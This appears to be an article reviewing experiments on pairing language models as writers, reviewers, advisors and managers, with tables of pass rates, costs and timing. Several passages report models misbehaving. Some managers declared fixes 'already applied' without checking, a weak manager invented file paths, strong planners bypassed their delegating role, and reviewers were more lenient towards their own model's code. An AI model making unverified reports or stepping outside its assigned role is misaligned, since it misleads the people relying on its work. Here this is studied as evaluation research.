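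| Writer | Reviewer | Problems passed | Pass rate | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per problem | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112.4 |
| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86.2 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 135.8 |
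| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118.0 |

GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own programs, so a review can help even without a stronger model. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude does more checking while it writes, which leaves less for a reviewer to find. The times are consistent with this, since GPT-5.5 took less than half as long per problem as Claude and was still faster after its own review. But some of the gain could come from spending more time on the problem. Both models ran at a "high" reasoning setting, and the experiment did not test GPT-5.5 alone at a higher one.

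Claude's gain as a reviewer is also hard to interpret. Claude had to return a complete program, and it could solve 91.4% of these problems by itself. If it had ignored GPT-5.5's drafts and written its own programs, the pass rate would have been about as high as the 89.7% it reached by reviewing. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from finding mistakes in the drafts and how much came from Claude's ability to solve the problems.

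### What each review fixed and broke

A review raises the pass rate only if *f*/*r*, the fix rate divided by the regression rate, exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the writer's success rate alone. GPT-5.5 alone passed 83 problems and failed 33. Claude's review therefore had *f* = 26/33 and *r* = 5/83. The same calculation for all four reviews gives:

| Writer and reviewer | *f* | *r* | *f*/*r* | Must exceed | Change in pass rate |
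|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 79% | 6.0% | 13.1 | 2.5 | +18.1 points |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 64% | 7.2% | 8.8 | 2.5 | +12.9 points |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 30% | 2.8% | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 30% | 12.3% | 2.4 | 10.6 | −8.6 points |

Working alone, Claude failed only ten problems. Each reviewer fixed three of them, but the two broke different numbers of correct programs. GPT-5.5 broke 13, so its review would have lowered the pass rate even if it had fixed all ten failures.

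Claude's high success rate explains much of the difference between the two orders, but probably not all of it. If GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken Claude's programs at the same rates as its own, it would have fixed about six and broken about eight, for a net loss of one or two problems, but the actual loss was ten. The stronger writer alone would therefore have turned GPT-5.5's gain of 15 problems into a slight loss, and the rest of the loss came from GPT-5.5 doing worse on Claude's programs than on its own. This division is rough, because the mistakes left in a strong model's work are likely to be harder to find.

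Each reviewer also broke a smaller share of its own model's correct programs than of the other model's. The counts are too small to establish a pattern, but such a pattern would fit Cuadron and Gupta's finding that their stricter reviewers were more lenient towards code from their own model. That leniency saves correct programs but lets more wrong ones through.

### Order or strength?

Xiang and colleagues compared conditions with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where two conditions gave different results. If the conditions were equally good, each of those problems would be equally likely to favour either one. Claude working alone and Claude with GPT-5.5 as reviewer differed on 16 problems, and Claude did better alone on 13 of them. After correction for the number of comparisons in the study, the p-value was .046 for this comparison and .001 for Claude's review of GPT-5.5.

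The two orders gave different results on 18 problems, 13 of which favoured Claude as reviewer. The p-value was .096 before correction and .14 after, so the experiment doesn't establish that either order produces better final programs. It does provide good evidence that Claude's review helped GPT-5.5, and weaker evidence that GPT-5.5's review hurt Claude.

The design also can't separate the effect of the models' order from the effect of their strength. Xiang and colleagues tested only one pair, in which Claude was both the stronger writer and the better reviewer, so the results could reflect any strong model reviewing a weaker one. Testing two models with equal success rates in both orders would show whether some models are better suited to reviewing.

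Xiang and colleagues say the regressions happen because GPT-5.5 tends to discard a working design and start again, while Claude makes small repairs. In one problem about medians, Claude's program kept its numbers in a sorted list and passed. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with another data structure, a heap, and the new program failed. But most of the other examples don't support the contrast. The example of a careful repair is attributed to Claude, but the paper's table of cases lists it as GPT-5.5 repairing its own program. In one of the two examples of heavy rewriting by GPT-5.5, the model just deleted a single safeguard. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often each model rewrote a program.

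The instructions may have encouraged unnecessary changes. The reviewer could return the original program, but it never had to decide separately whether to intervene. Xiang and colleagues propose adding that decision. A developer could also have the reviewer send comments and let the writer edit the code. When Cuadron and Gupta told executors that correct work had failed, about 98% of it still passed after the unnecessary repair, so there may be fewer regressions if only the writer edits the code.

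At least one of Claude's 26 fixes corrected formatting, not the program's logic. GPT-5.5 had left marks around its code that the evaluator couldn't read, and Claude removed them.

### The cost of a fix

Net fixes are fixes minus regressions, or the number of additional correct programs. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs added 21 net fixes and cost about 25 cents per problem, or $1.40 per net fix according to Xiang and colleagues. GPT-5.5's review of its own programs added 15 at about $0.95 each. Using Claude instead of GPT-5.5 as the reviewer therefore produced six more correct programs, at an additional cost of roughly $2.50 each.

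Switching the writer from GPT-5.5 to Claude was much cheaper. Claude alone produced 23 more correct programs than GPT-5.5 alone for less than four cents more per problem, or about $0.18 for each additional correct program. Claude alone was also cheaper, faster and slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer. On these problems, a developer who could use either model as the writer had no reason to pay for a review. Review makes sense if GPT-5.5 has to write the code, or if the answer has to arrive within about 70 seconds, which GPT-5.5 managed even when it reviewed its own code.

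The balance may differ on tasks where running the stronger model throughout is expensive. Anthropic's advisor reads the trajectory but writes only short advice, which avoids the cost of producing the whole solution twice.

### Directing the work instead of reviewing it

A strong model can also guide a weaker one before it makes any changes. Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, tested this on tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs in open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the manager. It read the bug report but had no access to the code. GPT-5-mini was the worker and could read files, edit them and run commands. The full procedure had four stages:

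1. The manager suggests what the cause might be and writes up to three questions about the code.
2. The worker investigates and reports back. The manager can ask for more information, for up to three rounds in total.
3. The manager writes a plan with specific changes.
4. The worker carries it out, and the manager approves the result or asks for revisions, again for up to three rounds.

In the index example, the manager might have the worker list the indexes on the orders table before the query is changed. The manager can't check this itself, so it can only get the information through the worker.

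Liu also tested a simpler loop in which the worker starts immediately and the manager only reviews its changes and a summary of its actions.

| Arrangement | Manager | Worker | Tasks | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full direction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | 200 | 62% |
| Strong model alone | None | Sonnet 4.6 | 200 | 60% |
| Review only | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | 199 | 53% |
| Weak model alone | None | GPT-5-mini | 200 | 51% |
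| Full direction by the weak model | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 50 | 42% |

Full direction raised the weak model's success by 11 points, while review alone raised it by only 2. Xiang and colleagues found a much larger gain from review, probably in part because their reviewer could write the final program itself, whereas Liu's manager could only send comments for the worker to act on.

The gap between directing and reviewing is less certain than it looks in the table. Liu changed the review loop's instructions between batches of tasks, and the loop's success rate varied from 36% to 63% across batches. Liu estimated that full direction used about twice as many tokens as the review loop.

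The 50 tasks with a weak manager are a better test of whether the extra computation was enough by itself. On those tasks, the worker alone fixed 44% of the bugs, the worker with a weak manager 42%, and the worker with a strong manager 64%. The weak manager brought no visible benefit, even though that arrangement used about five times as many tokens as the worker alone. Liu concludes that direction by an equally weak model does harm, but the difference between 42% and 44% is one task, which is too little to show harm. The benefit of the procedure therefore seems to depend on the manager.

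Managers also made unverified assumptions. In early versions, Liu let the manager read the repository. It would open a file, compare it with what it had learned about the project in training, and report that the fix was "already applied". These versions solved at most one of five development tasks, compared with two or three after Liu removed the manager's access. Five tasks are too few to settle whether checkers should have tools, but a model with access to the evidence may still rely on what it expects to find. The weak manager also made up plausible file paths, and the worker then used its attempts following a plan based on them. Liu describes these errors but doesn't count them.

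A worker needs some freedom to reject a false premise in its instructions. On a 50-task subset, Liu compared three ways of wording the manager's plan. Workers that had to follow the plan exactly fixed 26 bugs and produced no usable change in eight other cases. Workers that could always use their own judgement fixed 27, but sometimes abandoned correct plans. Workers fixed the most bugs, 32, when they could adapt the plan on their first attempt but had to follow the manager's corrections on later ones. By then, the manager had information about how the code differed from its assumptions. Liu warns that identical runs can give different results, so differences on 50 tasks are only suggestive.

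### When a weaker model leads

Liu never tested a weak manager with a strong worker. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), a study of how to choose models for different roles, describes a case where this pairing worked far better than using the strong model in both roles. Accuracy was 31.71% with Claude Opus as both planner and solver, but 74.27% when Ministral 3 8B, a small and cheap model, replaced Opus as the planner. According to the report, the small planner handed work to the solver more reliably.

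The small model's plans were not necessarily better. A planner that passes the question on can do well if the solver is strong, while a more capable planner may try to answer the question itself without the solver's tools. Similarly, when Liu's managers could read files, they drew their own conclusions instead of sending a worker to investigate. In both studies, a strong model did badly in a role that required it to delegate. The result is little help in judging whether a weak model can find mistakes in a strong one's work.

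A small model can also learn to give advice. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes a method in which a small advisor reads each task and writes guidance for a larger model, which then attempts the task with that guidance in its prompt. The training works as follows:

1. The advisor writes advice for a task.
2. The larger model produces an answer, and a program scores it.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the advisor so that it gives more of the advice that led to high scores.

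The larger model never changes, so the method works even with commercial models whose parameters are secret. A developer can also train the advisor with a cheap model and then use it with a more expensive one. According to Chawla's *Advisor Strategy in Agents*, the researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used Qwen2.5 7B as the advisor.

Such an advisor doesn't need to be better at the task than the model it advises. Suppose a company trained one on its own database jobs, and jobs went better when the executor listed the indexes first. The advisor could learn to recommend that step from many scored attempts at similar tasks, even if it couldn't write a good query. The rule that the stronger model should check therefore has exceptions, because a model that is weaker in general can still be better at predicting what goes wrong in one kind of work.

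However, an advisor is trained on the score, so it can learn to rely on unverified assumptions that happen to be true, just as an executor can. To train it to recommend checks, a developer would have to include enough jobs where the usual assumption is false, or score the checks directly.

### The pairs Anthropic permits

Anthropic makes relative strength a technical requirement for its advisor tool. The advisor must be at least as capable as the executor, according to Anthropic's own ranking, and a request with an invalid pair returns an error. The ranking compares individual models, so a newer model from a smaller line can advise an older one from a larger line. These are some of the pairs that Claude Code accepted in October 2026:

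| Executor | Permitted advisors |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Any Fable, Opus or Sonnet model, or Haiku 5.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | Any Fable or Opus model, Sonnet 5 or later, or Haiku 5.5 |
| Opus 4.7 or 4.8 | Any Fable model, Opus 4.7 or later, or Sonnet 5.5 |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Any Fable model, or Opus 5 or later |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 or 5.1 |

The requirement is a product decision, and the documentation gives no results for weaker advisors. The requirement would exclude the kind of specialist the Berkeley researchers trained.

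Models of equal rank may advise each other, and a model may advise itself. Anthropic suggests pairing Opus with Opus for high-stakes tasks where an independent check matters more than cost, and Sonnet with Sonnet as a cheaper way to catch routine oversights, but again gives no results. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing its own programs. An advisor has more information than that reviewer did, since it sees every tool result, and it can point out a missing check. However, two copies of a model may still accept the same guess without checking it.

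Anthropic also says that the advisor's benefit shrinks as the executor's capability approaches the advisor's. One reason, based on the formula for fixes and regressions, is that a better executor leaves fewer failures to fix and more successes to break. Another is that an advisor with similar knowledge is less likely to know something the executor doesn't. GPT-5.5's large gain from reviewing itself suggests that the capability gap isn't the only factor. An executor that has checked little of its own work can benefit from review by an equally capable model.

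Anthropic later reported a benefit with stronger models than it first tested. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, on 482 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 alone solved just over 75% at $0.75 per task, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor solved 84% at $1.40, and Fable 5 alone solved 92%. Sonnet consulted Fable about once per task, and the pair cost 63% as much as Fable alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. That puts Fable alone at about $2.20 per task.

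By these figures, adding the advisor costs about $7 for each additional task solved, and switching to Fable costs between $8 and $9. These costs are close enough that the choice depends mainly on how many failures a developer can tolerate. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, the stronger model alone was both better and cheaper than the pair.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5 as a planner that hands tasks to Sonnet 5 workers, which resembles Liu's arrangement. The Decoder reports that on BrowseComp's web-search questions, this setup achieved 96% of Fable's own performance at 46% of the cost. Without a score for Sonnet alone, we can't tell how much the planning contributed.

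### When to ask for advice

Under Anthropic's suggested instructions for coding, the executor first calls the advisor after reading the relevant files and before changing anything. The advisor has little to assess before then, and advice given later may come too late to save the work.

Anthropic also measured what happens when a developer changes this timing. One change was a short reminder, sent if the executor hadn't called the advisor before its second turn (a turn is one executor response, including any tool calls). Another was stricter instructions that required the executor to call the advisor before its first edit.

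| Executor and task | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Reminder before turn 2 | About +7 points |
| Sonnet | Reminder before turn 2 | No measurable effect |
| Opus | Reminder before turn 2 | Slightly lower |
| Tasks where the first call normally came at turn 7 or later | Reminder before turn 2 | −3 to −4 points |
| Haiku 4.5, coding | Stricter instructions | About +7.5 points |
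| Haiku 4.5, browsing | Stricter instructions | About −4 points |
| Opus, tasks where it called too rarely | Stricter instructions | +7 to +10 points |
| Opus, mixed tasks | Stricter instructions | About zero |

The reminder only suggested a call, but Sonnet made one immediately in 74% of the runs that received it, and Haiku in 98%. Anthropic describes the loss of 3 to 4 points as a correlation and warns that an early call can replace a better one later. An executor that normally waits until turn 7 may be using the earlier turns to gather the evidence that makes the advice useful. On a browsing task where executors already called the advisor in 86% of runs, the reminder led to more calls and did no harm.

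The stricter instructions for Haiku improved coding but reduced accuracy on a set of 1,266 browsing questions, where 4 points is about 50 answers. These changes can't be attributed to the rule about the first edit alone, because the same instructions also told Haiku to call before giving a recommendation and at several other points. Anthropic compared the whole set of instructions with its default ones and didn't test each rule. After taking these measurements, it added an exception for commands that only read files.

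The difference may arise because a coding agent usually reaches a clear point where it stops reading and starts making changes. A browsing agent may change nothing, and its next search often depends on the page it has just read. An advisor without search tools can contribute little at that point and might steer the agent towards an answer that only sounds right. Anthropic does not explain the loss, so this is a guess.

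General instructions to check can also waste effort on facts the agent has already checked. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) describes a customer-service agent on Opus 5 that was told to "verify twice" and looked up the order twice for every refund. Repeating a reliable look-up adds almost no evidence, and it doesn't test assumptions the agent never thought to check.

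Martin also says that Claude may skip checks it would normally make when a developer sets its reasoning effort too low. Anthropic suggests pairing Sonnet at medium effort with an Opus advisor, and says this pair performs about as well on coding as Sonnet at its default effort and costs less. Similar scores don't show that the two setups make equally few unverified assumptions, because Sonnet could skip more checks at medium effort while better plans from the advisor make up for the resulting failures.

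### Advice or a direct check?

The price of a consultation helps to decide when it is worthwhile. Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, lists August 2026 prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Opus 5, and $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5. Suppose Sonnet has built up a trajectory of 30,000 tokens and calls Opus, which writes 1,600 tokens, including its reasoning. The call costs:

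30,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 1,600 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.15 + $0.04 = $0.19

If Sonnet instead runs `\d orders`, it must reread its own trajectory to interpret the result. That costs about six cents, or less than one cent if the server has stored the earlier text for reuse at a tenth of the price. The direct check is cheaper and answers the question, while the advisor can at best tell Sonnet to run the same command.

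If the executor already treats the index as uncertain, it should therefore look it up and save the advisor for questions that no single command can answer, such as which of several explanations fits the evidence. A developer might also require an advisor call before any change that is hard to undo, since the executor may not flag the assumptions that need checking. If a mistake costs an hour of work at $60, 19-cent calls save money when they prevent more than about one such mistake per 316 calls, ignoring false alarms.

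### Counting assumptions in both orders

Xiang and colleagues counted programs that passed, and Liu counted bugs that workers fixed. Neither study counted unverified assumptions, so neither shows which order of models leaves fewer of them. The contest problems are a particularly poor guide because the problem statement contains everything the writer needs, and there is no database or server to inspect.

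The best order of roles for catching false premises could differ from the best order for passing tests. A strict reviewer, such as GPT-6 Astra in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, could do a lot of damage if it rewrote whatever it rejected. It could expose more false premises if the executor checked each objection before acting on it. A test of role order therefore has to specify what the executor does with the reviewer's comments.

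The six conditions used by Xiang and colleagues would be a good basis for such a test. The executors would work on real systems, each in two copies that differ in one fact, such as whether the orders table has the index. Annotators would remove the second model's messages from each trajectory, so that they couldn't tell which condition it came from, and count the executor's unverified assumptions. For a reviewer that sees only finished work, they would also have to count the assumptions that remained in the final version, because a review can't prevent an assumption that the writer has already made. Each model working alone would need the same total budget as a pair.

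The number of runs needed depends on how often executors make these assumptions. If the rate is 4.6%, as in Anthropic's sample of everyday uses, a researcher would need nearly 1,000 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that a second model halves it. If the tasks are designed to mislead, and the executor alone makes a false assumption in 25% of them, about 150 runs per condition would be enough. Six conditions would take roughly 6,000 runs at the lower rate and 900 at the higher one.
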